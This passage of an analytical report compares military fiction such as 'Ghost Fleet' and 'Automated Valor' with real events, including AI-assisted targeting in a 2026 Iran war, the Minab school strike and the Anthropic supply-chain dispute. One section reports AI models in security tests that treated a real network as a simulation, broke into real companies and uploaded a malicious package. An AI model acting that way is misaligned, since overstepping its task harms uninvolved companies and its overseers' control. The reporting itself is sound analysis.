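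This looked like a sensible choice in 2015 because the Navy was developing the weapon, which satisfied Cole and Singer's rule against "vaporware". But according to TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years*, a railgun needs so much power and cooling that its batteries and other equipment take up a lot of space. Repeated firing also wears out the barrel, which reduces range and accuracy and can make the gun dangerous. The Navy fired its prototype at a test site in Virginia and had moved it to the White Sands range in New Mexico by 2019. It repeatedly postponed a test at sea and never held one.

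Army Recognition, a defence news site, puts the cost at roughly $500 million over more than ten years. The Navy's budget request for the 2022 fiscal year included no further research money and proposed suspending the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026). The Navy moved its spending to hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and lasers.

The real *Zumwalt* is getting hypersonic missiles instead of a railgun. *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), a report by the federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office, finds that the refit of the ship and its two sisters is 24 months behind schedule. The contractor had to cut out more cabling than planned, equipment failed in the ship's complicated electrical system, and the Navy added 230,000 hours of unplanned work to the contract. The first test launch from the ship is now due in 2027. In the novel,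 a crew refits the same ship during a war and takes it into battle. Shipyards do work faster in wartime, but the story mostly leaves out difficulties like these.

The Navy has not entirely abandoned the railgun. In February 2025 a Navy team fired the old prototype for three days at White Sands. TWZ could not establish why, because the office that sponsored the test works on hypersonic technology in general and may have wanted the gun only as test equipment. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a new class of battleships that would carry a railgun. CRS's *Navy Guided Missile Battleship (BBG[X]) Program* (2026) raises the question of whether the gun will be mature enough by the early 2030s, and projects that the first ship will enter service in the late 2030s or around 2040. Naval News' *GA Examining Role of Railguns on Trump-class Battleships* reports that General Atomics, which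 has built railguns for the Army, has said it needs the Navy to clarify what the weapon is for.

The Trump-class battleship may never be built. Ceder (2026) reported in *The US needs drones, not Trump-class battleships, Democrats argue* that members of Congress had defeated a Democratic attempt in June 2026 to remove $1 billion for starting work on it. In August the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) that 15 ships would cost about $275 billion. After Democratic victories in November's midterm elections, Trevithick and Altman (2026) asked in *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* whether the programme would survive, since members of both parties had already been turning against it.

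Singer and Cole treat a failed prediction as a successful warning when they count the railgun's early retirement as a "Ghost Fleet moment". Calling the retirement too early assumes that the gun would have worked at sea and been worth its cost, and nobody has shown either. In Singer and Cole's favour, the novel is about a navy that needs equipment it had put away, and the real Navy has now gone back to the railgun. But this renewed interest depends largely on a battleship that Congress may not pay for.

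Other navies have made more progress. TWZ reports that a prototype railgun appeared on a Chinese ship in 2018, and that in 2025 Japan fired one from a ship at a real target vessel, the first known case. The novel would therefore count as right if the question were whether any navy would do this by the end of 2025, but wrong if it were whether the US Navy would have the gun in service. The second question is fairer, since American sailors fire the gun in the book.

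### Wars without a purpose or an ending

Jacobsen admires all three novels for stretching the imagination, but he doesn't accept "It's just fiction" as an excuse for mistakes by novelists who set out to influence policy. His most serious objection is that none of the books offers a sensible strategic reason for the war. The route to war in *Ghost Fleet* is contrived. By replacing the Communist Party with the Directorate, the authors avoid dealing with the real party's aims and limits, and they also set aside the economic ties between the two countries. Jacobsen calls the invasion of Hawaii outlandish.

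Ziarnick agrees about the cause of the war, which he calls a "mechanical rationale". China seems to want a rich mineral deposit in nominally American waters, and the book gives it little other motive except a sense of national destiny. He also notices that the Chinese admiral follows Japan's 1941 plan almost exactly, except that he conquers Hawaii. If so, the authors based their opening on the last Pacific war and added newer weapons, much as the novelists before 1914 based their battles on the Franco-Prussian War.

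Jacobsen also complains that cyber and autonomous systems in these novels work like magic. Hackers tend to hit exactly the right machines at the right moment. The Chinese plan in *2034* spans the world but meets almost no "friction", the military term for the small things that go wrong in war. Jacobsen argues that Ryan's robots and networks achieve far more than real ones will be able to in the near future. He made that forecast in 2023, and AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the beetles may seem less out of place in 2028 than they did to him. His point about friction is stronger, because a more capable weapon can still fail when an enemy jams it, deceives it or patches the software it was meant to attack.

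Nuclear weapons are central to *2034* but have little part in the other two. Ryan avoids the danger in his final chapters. It is nearly absent from *Ghost Fleet*. China's ability to find American missile submarines partly explains this, but the United States would still have nuclear missiles on land, and a government that had just lost Hawaii might use them. Jacobsen thinks the risk of escalation would overshadow any real war between the two countries. If he is right, leaving it out changes every decision in the plot, because both sides would fight more cautiously or not at all.

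Finally, Jacobsen finds that each book needs a *deus ex machina*, an outside rescue that ends a plot the characters can't end themselves. The rescue is a superweapon in *Ghost Fleet*, India's intervention in *2034*, and technology the Americans had been saving in *White Sun War*. He doubts that the Chinese Communist Party could accept defeat after risking so much on Taiwan, and Ryan leaves the rest of his world war for another book. Jacobsen also considers all three novels deeply centred on the United States, although the ending of *2034* shows that other powers have their own interests.

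In the 2025 interview, Singer and Cole reject one criticism of this kind. They complain that an unnamed American military professor misread them as techno-optimists who think technology decides wars, and say they meant that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet*, Adin Dobkin's favourable 2015 review in The Strategy Bridge, supports them. Dobkin found that technology in the novel is not all-powerful, and liked the way old, current and future equipment interact on the battlefield.

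In the novel's opening, America loses because it trusted sophisticated weapons that an enemy could switch off, which supports the authors' view. The ending is much better evidence for the critics. Jacobsen calls it a textbook case of the American way of war, in which grit and superior technology win battles and everybody assumes strategic success will follow.

### Whether the authors or the plot are to blame

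Some of these faults probably come with the form. A war novel has to give a reason for the war, even if its author believes that no sensible government would start one. It also needs an ending, preferably after a climax, and characters for readers to follow. Ryan puts American troops on Taiwan before the invasion, which lets him describe the ground fighting through their eyes, but a planner should not treat their presence as a considered forecast.

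Older novels support this explanation. The Diplomat describes Karl Eisenhart's *Die Abrechnung mit England* ("The Reckoning with England"), published in 1900, in which Germany defeats the Royal Navy with a wonder weapon, an electrically powered battleship. In Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, a junior member of Parliament organises a guerrilla campaign against the German occupiers. *Ghost Fleet*, published more than a century later, has both a guerrilla campaign and a warship with an electric wonder weapon, though the enemy is different. Bywater and Hackett also had trouble ending their wars, so the failings of five particular authors are unlikely to explain the endings.

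Jacobsen offers another explanation for the endings, which is that the war itself would be a catastrophe with no clear way out. He does not think the authors lack imagination. On this view, a staff officer writing a report would do no better. That seems right, except that the staff officer, like Bloch, would not have to supply an ending. Ryan compromises in his epilogue by giving readers a victory and then telling them that the war went on.

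Other faults were the novelists' choices. Ackerman and Stavridis built a whole plot out of nuclear escalation, so a novel does not have to leave it out. Ryan kept the Communist Party in power and gave its leaders domestic politics to worry about, so Singer and Cole did not need to replace the Party with the Directorate. Effortless hacking lets a novelist cripple the stronger side in a few pages, but a cyberattack that only partly works would also make a good scene.

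The Diplomat suggests that such choices follow national habits. Future-war writers usually exaggerate the enemy's strength, because that makes a better story and a stronger warning. They also tend to imagine the kind of war their own country's strategists would like to fight. British writers before 1914 wanted decisive naval battles. Americans in 2015 expected cyberwar and a contest of long-range weapons, at which, according to the article, they would excel in the long run. If this is correct, officers are likely to find a novel realistic partly because it matches their views, so their praise, such as the endorsements of *Ghost Fleet* by four-star admirals, is weak evidence of its accuracy.

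### Trends, weapons and decisions

Reviewers largely agree that *Ghost Fleet* handles technology better than strategy. Ziarnick gives it a qualified "yes" as a guide to modern warfare. He praises its plausible battlefield uses of new weapons, its treatment of American weakness in space and in chip manufacturing, and the more than 20 pages of notes that let readers look up the real machines. He also expects readers to remember an interesting technology but forget every character's name. Jacobsen calls the book a tactical laboratory and does not recommend it for serious thinking about strategy.

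Those judgments concern how plausible the book seemed, but its record since then does not divide so neatly between politics and technology. Its political forecast of a closer partnership between China and Russia was right about the direction. Its technological forecast about the railgun was supported by research and a working prototype, but was wrong about the US Navy. The authors were much better at noticing developments that had already begun than at predicting what governments would do about them, and buying a weapon is as much a government decision as going to war. In 2015 a naval officer could have used *Ghost Fleet* as a good list of technologies to read about, but not to predict which ones the Navy would still be funding in 2022.

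## Stories about AI in war beside its actual use

Anyone who starts with a novel and searches the news for matches will find some, as Singer and Cole did with *Ghost Fleet*. Starting with the news is a harder test because nobody can then choose the events to suit the book. The test here uses five recent events: the use of AI-assisted drones in Ukraine, the US military's use of the Maven targeting system in the 2026 Iran war, the American strike on a school in Minab, the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and AI models breaking into real companies during security tests.

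The six works of fiction compared here include the Hollywood film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games dials into the military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. Daniel Suarez's novel *Kill Decision* (2012) is about swarms of drones that behave like weaver ants and choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Its palm-sized drones recognise a face and fire an explosive charge into the victim's head. In Singer and Cole's *Burn-In* (2020), an FBI agent in Washington tests a robot partner.

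The U.S. Naval Institute published Cole's short story "Automated Valor" in 2018. According to Task & Purpose's *The Future of Warfighting?*, the British Army had asked him what the operating environment would look like in the 2030s. In the story, three soldiers in an armoured vehicle fight Chinese infantry in Djibouti in 2039 under an AI commander called Churchill, which speaks to each of them in a different voice.

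The sixth work, the Defense One column, is too recent to test against most of the list. New America's *Fictional Intelligence* (2026) gives the title of the column's first story as "Mission ahead, heavens above", which came out in February 2026. Defense One had announced that it would cover space, special operations forces and China's presence in Latin America. The Anthropic dispute came to a head and the Iran war began at the end of that month.

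This is a small, informal check. A work "pictured" an event if it showed the same kind of machine doing the same kind of thing, and pictured it "in another form" if it showed the same mechanism or problem in a different setting. "Not found" is the weakest grade because absence is hard to prove. The grades for the films and novels are based on their main plots and on what their authors have said about them, so the check could easily have missed a matching scene in a chapter of *Burn-In*.

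### Drones in Ukraine

Fiction's most accurate forecasts were about drones. *Kill Decision*, *Slaughterbots* and "Automated Valor" all depict large numbers of cheap armed machines with software that finds the targets. Daniel Suarez deserves the most credit because *Kill Decision* came out ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

All three overstate how well the software works. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets", because the rest are under camouflage. In "Automated Valor", eight-legged explosive crawlers called roaches find enemy soldiers despite camouflage by detecting the carbon dioxide the soldiers breathe out. The drones in *Slaughterbots* hardly ever miss. Its makers wanted such weapons banned before they became common, and showing the drones fail would not have helped their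 case.

For now, the stories describe the machine accurately but overstate how much it can do without a person. Target recognition is improving quickly, so they may look more accurate in a few years.

### A thousand targets in a day

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search through drone video. Maven now combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troops, and presents a commander with options for attacking a target, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes officers planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

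US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that Maven helped find and rank targets and that the military had built Anthropic's language model, Claude, into Maven. Accounts differ on how much Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Pigman reports that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

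"Automated Valor" comes closest to this. Churchill lines up targets, and a 24-year-old gunner approves and fires. The division of labour is similar to Maven's, but the fight takes place in an underground car park against a single squad. None of the other works seems to depict an office full of staff officers working through hundreds of targets a day, which is probably how most military AI was used in 2026.

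Cole's story goes further than events have in one respect, since Churchill also gives the orders. The story's reviewer for the U.S. Naval Institute could accept an AI as a member of the team but not as its leader, reasoning that soldiers follow a person they admire and that a program with no life to lose can't be a hero. The Iran war supports this view so far, because AI did staff work there while officers kept command. But the story is set in 2039, and a machine that can hold a conversation with its crew is already much easier to believe in than it was in 2018.

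### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed at least 120 children. A UN mission later found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years, but American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target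 database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets.

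Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources said much the same. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Software that compared old and new images might even have caught the mistake. By September, however, Bloomberg had reported that the Pentagon's own inquiry found heavy reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence and rushed schedules, according to Chennamkulath. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

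The September accounts probably deserve more weight because they draw on the inquiry, but they still depend on anonymous officials. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that in October the Pentagon intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections. Outsiders cannot yet check what it contains about Maven.

*Burn-In* contains a small version of the same failure. Cole and Singer explain that their FBI agent's glasses draw on face-recognition cameras everywhere, but her network connects poorly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two agencies have separate budgets and buy separate systems. This good observation is the closest match to Minab in the six works. It was also a safe prediction. Cole and Singer say they are just as confident that the future will have traffic, and incompatible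 government databases are already common.

The crew in "Automated Valor" have much better information than the real commanders had at Minab. They know that the apartment tower above them holds about 270 civilians and that none is within ten metres of the expected fighting. Cole did foresee the legal worry. Churchill worries about civilian deaths and tells the crew to keep a log in case a hired gunship hits a wedding and they have to explain themselves at a court martial.

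A story outside the six comes closer to depicting the pressure on those commanders, although searching with Minab already in mind is bound to favour such a story. In Andrew Liptak's "Deficiency Agent", a support officer goes into the field with troops as what Liptak calls "a sort of interpreter" for an AI system (*Read my new short story, "Deficiency Agent"*). In an accompanying essay by Candace Rondeaux, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a commander has minutes to decide on a strike and the systems do not explain their advice. When the commander questions it, the institution answers, "Trust the algorithm and strike." Small Wars Journal's *What happens When AI replaces Human Judgement?* (2026) discussed both pieces on 4 February, 24 days before the strike on Minab.

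Rondeaux and Liptak were right to worry about pressure to act quickly. But the officers in their story have too little explanation of the AI's reasoning, while by Cohen's account the commanders in the Iran war had a clear warning and went ahead. Even a perfect explanation would have helped them little, because they were not going to wait for it.

### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic said in a statement that it had supplied Claude to the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions. It would sign only with companies that allowed "any lawful use".

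The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The military still used Claude in the war, which began on 28 February, because it had no replacement ready.

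Anthropic said that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead used a rarely invoked supply-chain statute. Judges have disagreed about whether this was lawful. The California court called the government's record "slim" and ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action by two votes to one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case.

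Nothing like this appears in the six works. This is a clear example of a policy surprise, and it forced military planners to start replacing part of their targeting system in the middle of a war.

Despite this omission, "Automated Valor" is full of contracts. A Swiss company rents out its gunship for 40 minutes through a United Nations exchange, Kenyan contractors fight on a 30-day job, and the conflict grew out of a financial dispute with the company that runs the port. But all these contractors do whatever the customer pays for, and nobody sells a weapon with conditions on its use. The crew come to distrust their AI commander because they think an enemy program has got into it. The appeals judges, by contrast, were worried about the supplier and the model itself. One called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic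 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

A story published in 2020 might well have anticipated part of the dispute, a supplier's objection to how an army used its AI. Pigman recalls that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. The government's reaction was much harder to predict. Novelists may have been no worse at predicting it than anyone else, but a fair comparison would need risk assessments that procurement officials wrote before 2026.

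### AI models that broke into companies

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in the summer of 2026 in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

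In 2026 the models treated a real network as an exercise. *WarGames* shows the opposite confusion. The film's computer starts what the teenager thinks is a game, and the officers watching their screens take it for a Soviet attack. When the teenager asks whether it is a game or real, the computer asks what the difference is. In both cases the machine was carrying out its assigned task, and the trouble came from people's mistakes about what they had connected it to.

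In "Automated Valor", a Chinese AI called a cracker breaks into Churchill, and Churchill learns from the encounter where the enemy is holding a captured British AI. The British crew also borrow a resident's network connection and the camera of a militia's sentry robot. These AI break-ins are deliberate acts of war between enemies, and nothing in Cole's story resembles a test that accidentally reaches an uninvolved company.

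| Event | Closest earlier fiction | Grade | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted drones in Ukraine | *Kill Decision*, *Slaughterbots*, "Automated Valor" | Pictured | Real drones miss more and need people more |
| Maven in the Iran war | "Automated Valor" | Another form | One firefight, not hundreds of targets a day |
| The Minab school strike | *Burn-In* | Another form | Unconnected police networks, no strike on a school |
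| The designation of Anthropic | None | Not found | No supplier sets conditions |
| Break-ins during security tests | *WarGames*, "Automated Valor" | Another form | Game taken for war, or deliberate attack |

Fiction anticipated one in five of the items on this list, or four in five if "another form" counts. The higher figure means little, because almost any event will resemble something in a large enough collection of stories. The differences between the stories and the events are more informative, because several involve the parts of the events that caused the damage.

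### Robots, uprisings and paperwork

Critics have long thought that fiction gives a lopsided picture of military AI. *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an essay from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that robots in science fiction are usually the enemies and enslavers of humankind. It quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of the US Naval War College, who said that no press article on AI in warfare could do without *WarGames*, *Terminator* or *Star Trek*, and Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons and wondered whether people would fear them at all if nobody had made the *Terminator* films.

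The essay reports impressions and conversations rather than a count of stories, and the six works only partly support it. None of the five older works is really about a machine uprising. People send the drones in *Kill Decision* and *Slaughterbots*, Churchill is loyal to its crew, and the computer in *WarGames* is playing the game it was asked to play. Rebellion seems to dominate the films people mention when they talk about military AI more than it does the fiction that soldiers commission or campaigners make.

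Fiction's emphasis on AI with a physical body is easier to confirm. In four of the five older works, the most important AI is a drone, a vehicle or a robot. Only one of the five real events, the drone war in Ukraine, depends on a machine of that kind. Officers use Maven on a screen, the models in the security tests had no bodies, and the Anthropic dispute was about the wording of a contract.

Fiction also gives more prominence to sudden decisions than to the slow work that comes before them, which is harder to dramatize. The officers in *WarGames* have minutes to decide whether to launch. The planners in the Iran war also worked quickly, but the list they worked from had taken decades to compile, and The Decoder reports that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old. Somebody could have prevented the strike at any time since 2019 by updating a record.

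Will Slocombe, who studies science fiction, blames military readers. He argues in The Conversation that planners take gadgets from stories but overlook how those gadgets affect people in them. He quotes the novelist Frederik Pohl, who said that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". His example is a report by British and German defence planners on human augmentation, meaning technology that enhances the body or the senses. The report hardly mentions the many novels about the inequality and conflict such technology might cause.

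In *The role of the military's science fiction*, Liptak argues the opposite and cites *Ghost Fleet*, *Burn-In* and *2034* as attempts to draw attention to worrying futures. The disconnected police network in *Burn-In* is a traffic jam in Pohl's sense. Military readers can also notice more than gadgets. The Naval Institute's reviewer was most impressed by the story's recruitment idea, in which 32,000 foreigners earn British citizenship through three-year military contracts, and thought the United States should consider it. This seems to strengthen Liptak's case a little, but one reviewer's response can't show what most officers take from a story.

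### Whether the rule against invented technology is to blame

Cole and Singer's rule against "vaporware" might explain why useful fiction catches trends and misses sudden breaks.

The five events give this explanation little support. If the rule were the cause, works made without it should have done better, but *WarGames*, *Kill Decision* and *Slaughterbots* missed the Anthropic designation as well. More importantly, the rule would have allowed nearly everything that *Burn-In* left out. By 2020 the target database was more than thirty years old, and government auditors were criticising it. Google had left Maven. In 2018 Congress had passed the supply-chain law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic. Singer and Cole apply their rule to machines, but they could have applied it equally well to laws, contracts and filing systems.

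"Automated Valor" also shows that a writer can depart from the rule. Its British ministries use "artificial general intelligences" to choose who may apply for citizenship, and nobody had anything like that in 2018. Cole's technology was more speculative than his portrayal of the politics of buying it.

General-purpose language models are the best test of whether following the rule makes writers miss abrupt changes in technology. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text and can then summarise documents, write code, answer questions and do many other tasks without being trained for each one. OpenAI had published the early model GPT-2 in 2019, and its much more capable successor, GPT-3, appeared in May 2020, the same month as *Burn-In*. The technology therefore satisfied the rule, but a writer still had to guess how far it would advance.

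*Burn-In* probably did not predict a single model that many people use for unrelated work. Its robot talks with the FBI agent and learns on the job, which shows some foresight, but computers in fiction had been talking for more than fifty years. In their 2020 account of the novel, Cole and Singer mention face recognition, augmented-reality glasses, lost jobs and biased algorithms. They would surely have mentioned such a model too if the plot had depended on one. A search of the full text and its endnotes could still prove this wrong.

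The omission matters because the Anthropic dispute depended on models of this kind. According to The News International, most parts of the US military used Claude daily by early 2026. Claude was also a commercial product with millions of civilian users, and Anthropic had views about surveillance and weapons that a traditional arms manufacturer would have been unlikely to write into a contract. A novelist who imagined AI as a robot owned outright by the FBI had no reason to consider what limits its maker would set on its use.

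## What commissioned fiction programmes have produced

A defence ministry that pays for stories has two advantages over a novelist working alone. It can ask for stories about whatever its planners have neglected, and it can write down in advance what would count as a correct prediction. Several armed forces have paid for fiction in the past twenty years, and France built one of the most elaborate programmes. Germany instead paid literary scholars to look for signs of coming wars in existing novels.

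### How Red Team Defense worked

A military red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses in its own side's plans. In the summer of 2019, France's Defence Innovation Agency, under its director Emmanuel Chiva, decided to set up a red team of science fiction writers, scriptwriters and illustrators. Their job was to invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060.

Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who worked on the programme, explain those dates in *La Red Team Défense* with the example of a nuclear missile submarine, which takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty. One that engineers started designing in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. They also cite a history of the US Army's forecasting since 1945, which found that most of the projections failed, and they blame the failures on methods that rely too heavily on past events.

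The ministry held a competition and chose Université PSL in Paris to recruit the writers and run the programme. *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), a study from the French institute Ifri, puts the budget at more than €2 million and describes five teams. The writers formed the Red Team and the ministry's staff formed the Blue Team. A Purple Team of academics supplied expertise, a White Team gave scientific advice, and a Black Team coordinated the others.

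The programme ran in yearly seasons. The writers, none of whom had military experience, began with an idea that planners had considered unthinkable. Scientists briefed them on the technology, and soldiers explained how the armed forces operate. The writers then worked out the consequences, from national strategy down to small-unit tactics, and the designers added illustrations, videos and 3D models. The ministry published some scenarios and classified others.

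Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, told the writers, "Surprise us!" According to Roussié and colleagues, the writers had "carte blanche" as long as their scenarios were believable, because otherwise officers would spend the whole meeting arguing about whether a scenario could happen. The organisers rejected forecasting by probability. They wanted to widen the range of futures the ministry considered rather than reduce its uncertainty about which one would happen.

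### Three scenarios, and what can be checked

The programme published eight scenarios. *P-Nation*, from the demonstration season of December 2020, begins with ecological disasters in the 2030s that drive millions of climate refugees to sea. People who have refused a government microchip join them there, and their floating shanty towns become the first nation without territory. It survives by hacking, attacking industrial sites and raiding the land for supplies.

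In *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, people retreat into "safe spheres", virtual communities that each show their members a different version of reality. According to Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*, 90% of Europeans belong to a safe sphere by 2040 and no longer share a common real world. In 2045, a flooded city faces the threat of a bioterrorist attack, and the European Union sends in the French military to evacuate people who don't believe the soldiers. The soldiers then stay for several years to help the old authorities shut down the most harmful spheres.

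*The Sublime Porte Reopens* is about a war in the Mediterranean. Missiles have become so fast that countries protect themselves with "hyperfortresses", networks of sensors and defences that neither side can breach. A nationalist junta in Troy threatens its neighbours, and Carthage pays for the neighbours' fortifications. In 2043 a single Trojan attack damages a Carthaginian ship. The war drags on until a crude nuclear weapon explodes in the atmosphere and Carthage joins it.

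None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can yet judge the main events right or wrong. Some of the background can already be checked, but it provides little evidence of the writers' foresight, because several countries were developing hypersonic missiles and people were complaining about online echo chambers before the season appeared. The most precise claim, the 90% figure for 2040, will be hard to score even in 2040 because the result depends heavily on what counts as belonging to an alternative reality. Most Europeans qualified years ago if joining an online community is enough, but perhaps nobody ever will if members must have stopped sharing a common world with their neighbours.

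The politics of the Mediterranean story will be even harder to score. "The Sublime Porte" was a name for the Ottoman government, so Troy is presumably Turkey, but the ministry can deny it. Fayet and Férey complain that the published scenarios never name a real adversary. They think this makes the scenarios harder for officials to use, and note that other countries do not take this precaution in their red teaming and wargames.

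Roussié and colleagues offer some evidence that *P-Nation*, which the ministry unveiled in December 2020, was timely. They mention a January 2021 report on climate change and armed forces, and a new energy strategy that Parly had presented about four months before the report. The strategy came before the scenario, and the report, which the ministry had itself ordered, appeared only weeks after it. Both suggest that parts of the ministry had already noticed the problem. The scenario may still have reached other parts, since Fayet and Férey list environmental issues among the subjects that French military foresight sometimes neglects.

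The programme was meant to foresee surprises in technology, but judging by the published summaries, none of its public scenarios is mainly about AI. The classified ones may be. The last season appeared in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of its two scenarios, *Facing the Hydra*, describes a brain implant that gives anyone instant skills, so that a hostile population can turn itself into an army whenever it likes. It was reasonable in 2023 to worry about people gaining expertise on demand, but by then software was much more likely than brain implants to provide it.

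### After the final season

The programme ended with a ceremony at the Banque de France on 29 June 2023. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* says more than 50 experts and scientists had taken part by then. In its 2023 review of innovation, the Ministère des Armées described the event as the end of an "exploratory phase" and promised a permanent version the following year.

This became RADAR, which the French procurement agency, by then headed by Chiva, launched in Paris on 7 November 2024. Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) describes a day on which students, company directors, engineers and people from the arts worked through a dystopian scenario called "France Fiction 2034", looked for present weaknesses and proposed remedies. RADAR's first book, *Menaces 2035* (2025), covers new bacteriological weapons, cognitive warfare, geo-engineering and "informational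 secession", which sounds very much like the safe spheres.

RADAR looks about ten years ahead, whereas its predecessor looked up to forty. Fayet and Férey reported in 2023 that some officials found the period from 2030 to 2060 too distant because they could not see how the world would get there from here. The ministry has not said that this criticism caused the change. RADAR also relies more on military experts and civilian decision-makers, the kind of people who already advise governments. Its predecessor relied on novelists, who were hired as outsiders to escape official habits of thought.

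The Ifri study is the closest thing to an outside evaluation, and its findings are mixed. People in the ministry's foresight community told Fayet and Férey that Red Team had "opened the chakras" of the hierarchy and acted as "itching powder" on neglected subjects. Fayet and Férey also call the programme a marketing tool for the ministry and find that its scenarios had not spread through the whole organisation. They recommend more effort to get the scenarios used in the offices that plan equipment. These findings come from interviews, and people who work in foresight have an interest in praising a foresight programme, though much of the criticism also came from them.

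Some evidence suggests that Red Team has influenced military training. According to the ministry's 2023 review, planners of ORION 2026, a large military exercise, were drawing on its working method to put the participating forces under pressure.

The Cour des comptes, France's national auditor, examined the armed forces' foresight work as a whole for the years 2017 to 2024. *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées* dates the revival of this work to 2022, three years after Red Team began, and credits the chief of the defence staff and the head of the procurement agency. An audit can establish whether an organisation works properly, but scoring the scenarios would require a list of questions with set dates, and nobody appears to have published one.

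### Stories for other armed forces

Most other programmes have been smaller. Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* describes several. The US Army's Cyber Institute at West Point and Arizona State University produced *Invisible Force*, a 71-page graphic novel about a drought in 2030 that leads to war between two African countries. In it, an information warfare specialist has to deal with false reports that American soldiers are destroying religious sites and giving refugees tainted vaccines. The Army's Mad Scientist initiative, which studies future warfare, has taken a more open approach, running writing contests on themes it sets. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's one-day Science Fiction Futures workshop in February 2016 produced an anthology set between 2030 and 2045.

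| Programme | Who chose the theme | Who wrote | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Defense (France) | The ministry set the period, the writers had a fairly free hand | Science fiction writers and artists | RADAR, ideas for a military exercise |
| *Invisible Force* (US Army) | Army Cyber Institute | The institute and a university laboratory | A teaching tool |
| Mad Scientist contests (US Army) | Army futures staff | Anyone who entered | Published stories |
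| Science Fiction Futures (US Marine Corps) | Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory | Workshop participants | An anthology |
| *Crisis in Zefra* (Canada) | Army foresight project | Karl Schroeder, a novelist | Reading for soldiers and future officers |
| Dstl stories (Britain) | Ministry of Defence | Singer and Cole, for the 2021 book | A further collection in 2026 |
| *Visions of Warfare 2036* (NATO) | Allied Command Transformation | Contributors to a 12-story anthology | Academic analysis |

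The table has no column for scores because there are none to report. The sponsors also say very little about what anyone did differently after reading the stories. In Britain, the stories may have changed little. Taylor (2024), a Royal Navy officer, writes in *Future War and Science Fiction* that the Ministry of Defence uses invented scenarios in research but invests too little in them for them to shape policy, because they seldom lead to a specific purchase. Defence reviews rely instead on the ministry's forecasts of trends.

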